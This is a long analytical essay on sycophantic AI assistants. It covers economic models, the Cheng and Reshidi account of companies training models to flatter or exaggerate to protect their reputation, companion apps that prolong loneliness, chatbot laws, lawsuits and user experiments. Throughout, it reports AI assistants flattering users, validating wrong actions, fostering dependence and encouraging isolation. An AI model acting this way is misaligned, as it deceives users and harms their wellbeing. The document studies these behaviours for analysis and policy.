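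Another remedy is to make sellers liable for bad service. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments in which experts sold services that customers could not judge. When AI agents played both roles in one-off dealings, only liability solved the problem, although competition between experts can also work in theory. Without liability, people dealing with people did much better than the AI agents. But for liability to work, someone must establish that the service was bad, which is feasible for a wrong dose of medicine but very difficult for a lost friendship.

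### One choice, three buyers

An invented example shows how impatience and hidden quality differ. Assistant A gives its user a benefit of 8 now and a loss of 3 later. Assistant B gives her 5 now and another 4 later. A is more pleasant now, but its total is 5 and B's is 9.

Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a buyer gives to later effects compared with immediate ones. A low β means strong present bias.

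| Buyer | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all effects, chooses for now | 8 − 3β | 5 + 4β | A if β is below 3/7, B if it is above |
| Cannot see later effects, chooses for now | 8 | 5 | A at any β |
| Sees all effects, chooses today for next month | 5β | 9β | B at any β above 0 |

The first buyer picks A only if she values later effects at less than about 43% of immediate ones. The second picks A however patient she is, because she doesn't know what the later effects will be. For the third, all the effects lie in the future, so β shrinks both totals by the same proportion and B's remains higher.

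An accurate label gives the second buyer the same information as the first. It changes her choice only if her β is above 3/7. Most people probably know something about the later effects, so suppose a buyer takes account of a share s of them. She then picks A whenever β × s is below 3/7. With s at one half, even a fairly patient person with a β of 0.8 picks A, because 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4. A label that raised s from one half to 1 would change the choice of everyone whose β lies between 3/7 and 6/7. Good labels could therefore change many choices if people are only moderately impatient.

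Unlike a label, a setting that people choose in advance solves the problem of impatience at any β, but only for people who know about the later effects. A buyer who doesn't know about them compares 8β with 5β and picks A for next month, just as she would for tonight. Someone who is very impatient and uninformed needs both the label and the advance choice.

The advance choice also has to last. When next month arrives, a buyer with a β of 0.3 values A at 7.1 and B at 6.2, so she wants to switch to A. A delay or nuisance would keep her with B if it reduced the value of switching by more than 0.9. For example, a request to make the assistant more flattering might take effect only the next morning. The same delay would burden someone who had chosen B by mistake, so it should be short.

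### When agreement makes an assistant look reliable

Even users who would rather hear the truth can give a company a reason to flatter them. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) describe a company that advertises that its model answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly. A user then asks about her taxes, where the model may be much less reliable, and judges from the answer whether the model is as good as advertised. The company wants her to conclude that it is. The company can't assess each question as it arrives, but in training it can shape how the model turns its own assessment into an answer.

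Suppose she expects a refund of $1,000 and the evidence the model finds points to $2,000. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between the two, and closer to the evidence when the evidence is more reliable. Cheng and Reshidi express this as a number between 0 and 1, and in their main illustration it is 0.97 for a model as good as advertised and 0.3 for the real one. The first model would answer $1,970, while the honest answer from the second is $1,300. (The refund is an invented example, but the two reliability figures are theirs.)

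An answer close to the user's expectation is therefore a sign of the weaker model. If the user never checks answers, the company does best if the model exaggerates, multiplying the distance between its honest assessment and her expectation by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8. The model then answers about $1,540. If she checks a quarter of all answers, regardless of their content, the best multiple falls to 1.19 and the answer to about $1,360. Even if she checks every answer, the multiple is 1.06. This is the opposite of sycophancy, because the answers are further from her own view than the model's honest assessment is.

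People may check some answers more than others, though. She may accept an answer near $1,000 but look up one that surprises her. A check harms the weaker model's reputation even when the model has been honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. The company therefore gains if the model gives answers she won't check. Any answer between $1,000 and $1,300 is sycophantic in Cheng and Reshidi's sense, because it is closer to her view than the model's own assessment is.

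In their illustration, the chance of a check is zero when an answer matches her view and rises to one in four when it is very surprising. With those odds, the best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments and exaggerates the rest. They also prove that, over any fixed range of assessments where checking rises with surprise, the best policy becomes sycophantic throughout once the advertised reliability is high enough. The company gets no direct reward for agreement in their analysis, so removing such rewards from training would not remove the incentive for sycophancy.

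More checking, if applied equally to all answers, only replaces flattery with exaggeration. Sycophancy fades as the model's actual reliability on a topic approaches the advertised level, and companies could narrow that gap by improving the model. Publishing a separate reliability figure for each topic might also help by bringing advertised reliability closer to actual reliability, though Cheng and Reshidi do not study that remedy.

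Cheng and Reshidi assume a pattern of checking rather than measure it. Their theory also fits some kinds of flattery better than others. It predicts exaggeration when nobody can check an answer, but Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic unusually often on relationships and spirituality, where answers are among the hardest to check. Human raters' preference for agreement probably explains more of the flattery there. Cheng and Reshidi's mechanism is more plausible for tax, law and medicine, where a suspicious user can look things up.

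### Products that people wish did not exist

The next problem can arise even when people are patient and well informed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a financial reason to answer truthfully, because their answers could determine what they were paid and whether they had to deactivate their accounts.

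| Average value to active users of keeping the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else stays on it | $55 | $47 |
| The other participating students have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The alternative is that all participating students leave, including the user | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit the app while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. About 60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out.

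The usual measure of a product's value compares using it with not using it while everyone else carries on. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that other people's use can make non-users worse off. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures imply that, compared with a world without TikTok, being on it is worth −$24 to the average user and being the only one off it is worth −$79. The usual measure gives the difference, $55, as the product's value. A company can therefore raise demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it.

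The students were not a random sample, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. They also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely favored it more strongly. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, people still valued the apps after taking everyone else's use into account, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the result for social media.

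Labels and advance settings don't help people escape this kind of trap, because each person is already making the best choice given what others do. The remedies in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) include ways for people to leave together, taxes, restrictions on children's use, and rules against features that mainly penalise non-users.

Most of this does not carry over to flattery or companionship. As Sotala argued, a woman who talks to an assistant at night loses nothing if her friends don't use it. Nor does she benefit from using the same one they do. Her friends' use could affect her more slowly if they took their troubles to assistants and had less time for hers, but we can't tell from the social media experiments whether that happens.

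The trap is more plausible where people compete. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child. The average offer rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some of the parents also read that students with unrestricted access had later scored nearly 20% worse on a test without AI. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills and raised the share who would prefer that no student used AI from 44% to 57%, but it barely changed what they would pay.

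Parents in the experiment were valuing access to AI in general, so it can't show that people feel forced to use an assistant that treats them badly. In schoolwork, though, pressure to use AI can also be pressure to use a worse assistant. A tutor that makes a student work out the answer may teach her more than one that gives it to her. But if her classmates hand in flawless essays that an assistant wrote for them, choosing the stricter tutor lowers her rank in the class. Labels or a better selection of assistants couldn't remove that disadvantage, but her school could by giving everyone the same tutor.

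### Whether bad assistants drive out good ones

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that competition leaves users of companion apps worse off. People come to these apps to feel less lonely, but competition pushes developers to maximise engagement, and a user who makes friends and stops needing the app is a lost customer. A developer can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness its product promises to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

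Muldoon and Parke also describe how companion apps make money. Many are free to start with and charge for extras such as romantic content, so a company can deepen a user's attachment and then profit from it. One app sent users a voice message they had to pay to hear, with a note that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold.

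In *AI Companion Piece*, Mowshowitz asks whether the same could happen to assistants generally. The version that maximises engagement and profit may seem better, attract more investment and become the one people use by default. He thinks good products can survive if their makers set them apart and earn a reputation, because many people will want a companion that encourages them to go out and make friends. He quotes the writer Byrne Hobart's objection that people will leave that companion for "the one who loves them just the way they are". Mowshowitz agrees that some will, and expects others to use both.

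Subscriptions are one reason to share his optimism. Suppose the planning self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model also decides whether to subscribe. A company can then charge her at most the benefit she expects. With the earlier numbers, that is 10 per visit when p is zero and 1 when p is 0.9, so a company that earns its money from subscriptions would want p to be zero. A company that earns money from each item she sees would prefer 0.9, because her visits are then almost three times as long.

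Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that companion apps already get most of their revenue from subscriptions, which makes their prediction less certain. Subscriptions don't refute the prediction, because when someone pays a fee in the middle of an emotional conversation, her planning self isn't making the decision. An annual fee that she pays on a calm afternoon is closer to a decision by her planning self. Muldoon and Parke also leave general assistants out of their argument because they consider the financial incentives behind those products markedly different.

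Repeat purchase is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If each month's use of assistant A or B has its later effect in the following month, someone who always uses A gets 8 − 3 = 5 a month, and someone who always uses B gets 5 + 4 = 9. But in the first month after a switch, a user who moves from A to B gets only 5 − 3 = 2, while one who moves from B to A gets 8 + 4 = 12.

| Switch | Before | First month after | Every later month |
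|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| From B to A | 9 | 12 | 5 |

A user of A who tries B for a month has her worst month yet because she still bears the after-effects of A, while a user of B who tries A for a month has her best because she still enjoys the benefits of B. A one-month free trial would therefore lead both to choose the wrong assistant. Reputation can correct this if it comes from long-term users, but reviews by first-month users would make the error worse.

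*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a race to the bottom. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away, participants said which way they were leaning and then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because the chatbot also told them things they hadn't considered.

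Conlon and Schwardmann gave some participants a version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. These participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

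This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies compete by flattering people more and more. But it fits a market that has settled at a level of flattery people like, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. When they compared models, they measured only first replies, whereas Claude's sycophancy in Anthropic's sample was twice as high when users pushed back. Their participants also rated each chatbot right after using it, when they could judge whether it had been pleasant and informative but not how months of its advice would affect them.

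## The case for trusted advisers and legal minimums

A user who has spent a year with one AI assistant can't compare it with the year she would have had with another. A community can make a rough comparison. If some families in a parish use one assistant and some use a rival, a person who knows them all may notice which families have stopped coming to parish events. Some people conclude that we should choose assistants through communities we trust. Others want the law to ban the worst treatment. Both groups accept that people should have a choice, but doubt that they can choose well alone.

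### What a trusted recommender adds

A trusted recommender is a group whose advice people follow when choosing products. The simplest thing it can do is pool its members' experience. Suppose that each member, after a year with an assistant, has a 55% chance of judging correctly whether it did her more good than a rival would have. If 101 members judge independently and the majority view is adopted, the group will be right about 84% of the time.

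The same arithmetic can make a group less reliable than its members. If flattery leaves each member with only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. A group therefore learns little by asking members whether they like their assistants. It would do better to ask how often they saw friends last month, and to compare long-term users of different assistants. Even then, the members who chose the sterner assistant may have differed from the others before they started using it.

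A group can also pay for tests that no single buyer would. Suppose it costs $20,000 to test how several assistants treat lonely or angry people over weeks of conversation, and that a better choice is worth $50 to each user. The test would then be worth $50,000 in total to a union's 1,000 members. Once the union publishes the results, outsiders can use them for free, so such testing usually needs dues, donations or public money.

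Members can also help each other keep to a decision. The very impatient buyer in the earlier example would switch from assistant B to the more pleasant A unless the nuisance of switching exceeded 0.9. Having to explain the switch to a friend from her prayer group might be enough. A group can also act together when one person would lose by acting alone. If all the parents in a class agree on a stricter AI tutor, no student loses rank by using it.

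Finally, a group can bargain. If 10,000 members each pay $20 a month, their business is worth $2.4 million a year. A company with a billion users would hardly notice, but a small developer might build an assistant to their specification. Bargaining also gives companies a financial reason to improve qualities that individual users can't easily see. If a recommender detects that an assistant's advice about friendships has improved, and its members follow the recommendation, the company can gain many customers at once.

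All this assumes that the recommender is competent and honest. A group that takes a commission from a developer has a reason to recommend that developer's product whatever its tests find. People also choose their groups, and someone who wants flattery can probably find a group that approves of it. But most people join a church or a union for other reasons, long before they want advice about AI, so a pleasant conversation with a chatbot has less influence on that choice than on their choice of assistant.

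### Communities that decide together

In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Brian Boyd makes a broader case for communities. "Amistics" is a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* for the choices cultures make about which technologies to adopt. The Amish weigh each new device, from roller skates to power tools, against their *Ordnung*, or rule of life, and different Amish communities reach different answers. Boyd admires the Amish less for their answers than for knowing that they are deciding, while other people mostly make such choices without noticing.

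Boyd thinks we can't decide which technologies to use until we know what kind of life we want, and that humanity as a whole doesn't agree on that. A company that sells to everyone has to speak for everyone, so its principles will be broad and bland. Families, congregations and circles of friends have more definite ideas, and people already settle most questions of this kind within them. For example, parents find it much easier to refuse their child a smartphone when the child's friends don't have one.

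He takes seriously an OpenAI-funded project by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the best attempt he knows of to speak for everyone. A chatbot asked roughly 500 people what ChatGPT should consider when it answers contentious moral questions. It turned their answers into short statements of values, and participants voted on which value was wiser in a given situation. Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process had represented their preferred value fairly, even if it hadn't won.

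Boyd, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, objects that power belongs to whoever decides which options people are offered. He cites a test conversation in which a parent says his son hates Ritalin and is bored at school. The Institute's chatbot suggests talking to the doctor and asks what a good school day would look like. Boyd might tell a fellow father to take the boy out of the school. He doubts OpenAI would ever let ChatGPT give that advice, wise or not, because of the criticism that would follow.

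If he is right, every large company has the same reason to leave out the same answers, and competition between them won't bring those answers back. Boyd would like researchers to build several assistants, each with the wisdom of one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of a single wise assistant for everyone.

The comparison with the Amish is imperfect because neighbours can see a car in the yard but not a conversation with a chatbot. A community can easily enforce a rule against owning a device, but it can enforce a rule about how members use one only if they are candid with each other. Its help is therefore least reliable for the private conversations in which flattery and attachment matter most.

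### Whose answer to a religious question

The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, has published *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, a proposal for assistants that serve people of every faith. It compares three ways a model could answer the question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" Boyd suggests that a chatbot should decline some moral questions until it knows which tradition the user wants it to answer from, which implies a fourth way.

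| Way of answering | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| True or false | The model's own verdict on the evidence |
| Pluralist | A brief summary of Christian, Muslim, Jewish and sceptical views |
| Principled pluralist | Several hundred words giving the Christian case, labelled as such, then an offer of other perspectives |
| By the user's own values | An answer from within the tradition she has named as hers |

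The manifesto rejects the true-or-false approach because Christians who liked the model's verdict on Jesus might not like its verdict on Muhammad or Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. It rejects the pluralist approach because 150 words are too few to explain a doctrine, and because listing views side by side implies that all are about equally strong. The Gospel Coalition recommends the principled pluralist approach, but only for core doctrines on which a religion's followers agree. Where followers disagree, the model would summarise their views. The Coalition also wants scholars from each religion to supply training material, such as glossaries for words like "atonement" that mean different things in different faiths.

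Principled pluralism bases the answer on the religion in the question, whereas Boyd's approach bases it on the person asking. If a Muslim asks about the resurrection, principled pluralism would give the Christian case, and Boyd's approach would give a Muslim answer. The difference matters more for everyday advice. The woman who is about to end a ten-year friendship doesn't mention religion in her question, so principled pluralism adds nothing to the answer. Under Boyd's approach, if she has told her assistant that she is a Christian and wants advice on that basis, the assistant could remind her that she believes in forgiveness.

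Answering by the user's own values is also the approach most easily abused. An assistant could use the language of the user's faith to approve whatever she already wants to do, though an answer true to that faith would sometimes be unwelcome. Anthropic found Claude unusually sycophantic about spirituality. Someone also has to decide what the tradition teaches, and a church has a better claim to do that than a software company.

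### Pressure, insularity and people without a group

Social pressure from a congregation can hold a member to a bad decision as well as a good one. If the congregation has recommended the wrong assistant, she may have to choose between using it and quarrelling with her friends. Her position is worse if the congregation runs the assistant and can read what she writes. She would then have good reason not to mention any doubts about her faith or complaints about her pastor.

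A group may also recommend an assistant that never tells its members they are wrong about anything the group believes. Principled pluralism offers some protection, because each answer ends with other perspectives. Boyd suggests having the assistants of different traditions talk to each other, and he wants communities to tolerate one another. That helps adults who can leave their community, but children didn't choose theirs and can't leave it.

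Boyd concedes that many people have no group to ask for advice. He also doubts that even the superintendent of a public school district, who answers to so many people, could act on a coherent idea of education. His remedy is to rebuild communities where they are missing, which would take years. The people most drawn to companion apps are often lonely, and so are among the least likely to have a group that could advise them. A consumer organisation could still tell them which app to avoid, but nobody would notice if they used that app anyway.

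### Treatment that no company should sell

Governments regulate food safety rather than relying on shoppers to avoid poisonous food. Goedecke, in *The case for regulating AI companions*, argues that assistants need similar rules because hooking people emotionally is so profitable that a large consumer company will drift towards it, even if no individual employee would choose to. He noticed that GPT-4o, then the free default in ChatGPT, was much more sycophantic than o3, which OpenAI aimed at professionals, and concluded that each model suited its audience. This is one user's impression of two models. It supports the idea that companies treat users in the ways those users reward, but it doesn't show what a law should ban.

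The case for a ban is clearest for children. Arguments for consumer choice depend on buyers knowing roughly what they want from life, and 13-year-olds are still working that out. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the watchdog Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. Trusted recommenders can protect only the children whose parents consult one.

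People in crisis are in a similar position for a different reason. A market corrects bad products after buyers have been harmed and switched to something else. Someone who is suicidal or delusional is in no state to compare assistants, and may not survive a bad choice long enough to switch.

Satisfying users does not protect other people either. A widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Even a perfect market in assistants, or a perfect recommender, would give users what they want without taking harm to others into account.

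Knox and colleagues call an AI companion harmful if people are worse off with it than they would be without it, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, an app that relieves someone's loneliness can still harm her if it also has a damaging feature that its developer could easily remove. A legal minimum can forbid particular features that do serious harm and that users would hardly miss, without requiring the best possible design.

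### What the laws require

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, relies mainly on notices and safety procedures. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for directing suicidal users to a crisis line. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and use reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies may be unsure whether the law covers general chatbots.

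The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill at the same time. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Newsom thought the bill might in effect ban children from using chatbots at all. In September 2026 he signed further laws. Levy (2026) reports that developers must now assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit.

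New York regulates the conversation itself. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. Some concern sexual content and self-harm. Others cover much of what this reference calls treatment of users:

- flattery or sycophancy
- suggesting that the chatbot is human or has feelings
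- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- offering what it presents as personal opinions
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- encouraging secrecy or isolation.

| | California SB 243 | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Minors, and adults until the company has checked their age |
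| Who can sue | People whom a violation has injured | The state attorney general |
| What a violation can cost | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Up to $25,000, plus damages and the company's gains |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

On a plain reading, New York's definition of a chatbot includes ChatGPT, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that no court or regulator has yet confirmed this. It is even less clear what the banned features cover. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked in Levy's report where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 16-year-old asked about ending a friendship, the law would bar her assistant from flattering her. It might also treat "I think you should wait until morning" as a banned personal opinion, and "how are you feeling now?"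 as a banned unprompted question about her emotions. A cautious company might therefore make its assistant neutral, which is not what the girl needs either.

Congress has not settled on a national rule. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, and a Senate committee advanced its own proposals in August, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that distort their behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children, but someone has to show the harm, which is difficult when the harm is gradual, such as a friendship that faded over a year.

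### Where the lawsuits stand

Courts have decided very little so far. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed the records up to October 25 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The most important ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against the maker of Character.AI, which she brought after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product, subject to product-safety law, for claims about defects such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the app expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

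Garcia and three other families settled, and their cases ended in October 2026 without fully resolving the question about speech. New York's law may raise it again, because banning flattery restricts what an assistant can say. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection that October. Lawsuits may not be the main reason, since Dupré (2026) also reports serious revenue problems in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

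Eight state governments sued OpenAI on October 14, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. No court had ruled on these claims by late October.

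Suing over false assurances gets around the hardest problem in holding sellers of credence goods liable. A state has to prove only that the company promised something it couldn't support, not that an assistant's advice made someone lose a friend. But a company can avoid liability by promising less. If the states win, assistants may come with fewer assurances and treat people just as they did before.

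### Autonomy, cost and whose idea of a good life

The paternalism objection is that legislators know less about a person's life than that person does. A widower who wants an affectionate companion app, and knows what it is, can fairly ask why legislators should have a say. New York doesn't forbid him to have one, but he must let the company check his age first. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier draft partly because such checks collect sensitive data about every adult. The law as signed reduces this problem by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data afterwards.

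The objection is strongest against rules that would stop informed adults from choosing something that mainly affects themselves. It is much weaker when a company has misled its users, or when users can override the rule, as with a reminder to take a break. It barely applies to young children or people in acute crisis, and it doesn't apply when someone other than the user is harmed. Most of the laws fit this pattern, since they focus on minors and suicide.

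Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. If it costs $500,000 a year to check ages, test a product and keep lawyers on hand, a company with a million users pays 50 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users pays $50. The Business Council of New York State also warned that the earlier draft, which let injured users sue, would expose small education companies and charities to legal costs they couldn't predict. The law as signed leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Large companies can also influence the rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to get states to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Strict rules could therefore leave users with fewer assistants to choose from and affect the biggest companies' products least.

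A detailed rule also favours one idea of a good life. New York's legislators evidently think a child should see a chatbot as a machine with no opinions or authority and a short memory for personal matters. Many parents will agree, but others might want a tutor that remembers their son is anxious about reading aloud, or one that speaks with some authority about right and wrong.

### Combining the two, and where they collide

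The law can ban products that almost every tradition condemns, such as those that encourage children to kill themselves or talk to them about sex. Such a ban imposes no particular creed, and it protects people who belong to no group. Trusted groups can then advise on questions that traditions answer differently, such as whether an assistant should urge forgiveness. If California's audits become public, a church or a union could also use them to judge assistants without paying for all its own tests.

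Trusted advisers and legal minimums conflict when a community wants something for its own children that the law forbids. Suppose a Catholic parish wants its teenagers to use an assistant that speaks as Saint Francis and remembers what each has been praying about. The assistant would break New York's rules on posing as a human character and, probably, its rules on using personal information from earlier sessions. The law makes no exception for parental consent or religious products.

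The law is sometimes right to overrule the group. New York also forbids chatbots to encourage a child to keep secrets, cut herself off from others or avoid professional help, and a controlling community might want an assistant that does all three. If parents could waive the whole law, the parish could have its Saint Francis character, but the children who most need these protections would lose them. A better exception would let parents waive the rules on characters and memory but not those on secrecy and isolation.

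## What people choose, and what weeks of use do to them

Sotala expected people to leave assistants that treat them badly, while Muldoon and Parke expected the most engaging products to win. Both predictions depend on which assistants users prefer when they can compare them, and on whether weeks of use change that preference. Researchers studied both questions in a series of experiments in 2025 and 2026.

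### Choosing among three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of choice in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three assistants, labelled only A, B and C in random order. One had instructions to agree with users and support their views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned their reasoning. Participants then picked the assistant they would most want to keep talking to.

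Most people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third or so expected if they had chosen at random. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a clear difference. People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

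So most of these people probably chose the sycophantic assistant because it was better at making them feel understood, not because they mistook agreement for expertise. People say they want something different from AI when they aren't talking to it. In a separate survey of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people cared much more about getting emotional support and recognition from friends and family than from an AI, but valued information equally from both. This looks like the familiar gap between what people plan and what they do on impulse, though the survey and the choice experiment involved different people.

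All three assistants ran on GPT-4o, which tends to validate users even without instructions to do so. To make the neutral version, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from each reply. Participants therefore couldn't choose an assistant that behaved as GPT-4o normally does. The 54.6% who chose the validating assistant preferred extra validation to none or to opposition, but we can't tell how many would have preferred it to ChatGPT's normal behavior.

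Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a similar preference. They had 800 people talk with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds, about a real conflict from their past. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

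| Average rating by users of the sycophantic version, compared with the other | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | 8% higher |
| Trust in its moral character | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |

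People described the two versions as objective or unbiased about equally often. Many of them took flattery for an honest assessment, which casts some doubt on the idea that users will notice flattery and leave.

In the live experiment, however, the critical version condemned users whether or not they had done anything wrong. Some users were right to give it a low rating, so the experiment isn't quite a test of flattery against honesty. A companion experiment avoids this problem by having 804 people imagine themselves in a written scenario in which online readers had judged the person to be at fault. The sycophantic reply contradicted that judgment and the other reply agreed with it. Participants still rated the sycophantic reply 9% higher for quality. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a paper with the same title in *Science*, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people.

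Cheng and colleagues also found that their sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. People in the live experiment were therefore choosing between an assistant similar to those already on the market and one that told them they had behaved badly, and they unsurprisingly preferred the first.

### When the ordinary assistant is one of the options

A company deciding whether to make its assistant more flattering needs instead to compare its present product with a more sycophantic one, and two experiments make that comparison.

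Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions about how to treat users. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The researchers measured how each version behaved before showing any of them to people.

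| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user in social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Took both sides' part when each described the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gave the correct answer after repeated pressure to change it | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

All four answered general knowledge questions about equally well when users didn't pressure them, so the instructions changed how the model treated people but not its general knowledge.

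Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. It also scored lower than the baseline for trust, and lower than all three others for respect. Neither sycophantic version scored detectably higher than the baseline on any of these measures. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small gain but would probably have detected one as large as the objective version's shortfall.

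People talked about as much with the objective version as with the strongly sycophantic one, averaging 3.6 and 3.3 exchanges per discussion, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were about equally good in every group.

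Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants liked extra sycophancy less, also asked them after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out one of these choices for 1 in 100 of them. They asked for the same chatbot about 65% of the time. The more sycophantic version lowered this share by only 1.5 percentage points, and ratings of usefulness and enjoyment by only 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

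These effects are tiny, given how different the two chatbots were. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's side in 62% of its arguments, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants cared more about which model they were talking to. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. A company could apparently make its assistant far more sycophantic and still gain several times the lost demand from its next upgrade.

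### A peak near what companies already sell

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the market has settled at the level of sycophancy people like. If so, an assistant's appeal should increase with sycophancy up to about that level, then stop rising or fall. This would reconcile experiments whose results seem to contradict each other.

| Experiment | Less sycophantic option | More sycophantic option | Which one people favoured |
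|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to treat the user's actions as wrong | About as affirming as commercial models | More sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Validation removed, or told to challenge | Told to agree and support | More sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary model | More sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Told to be sycophantic | No detectable difference |
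| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | Told to be more sycophantic | Less sycophantic, by a little |

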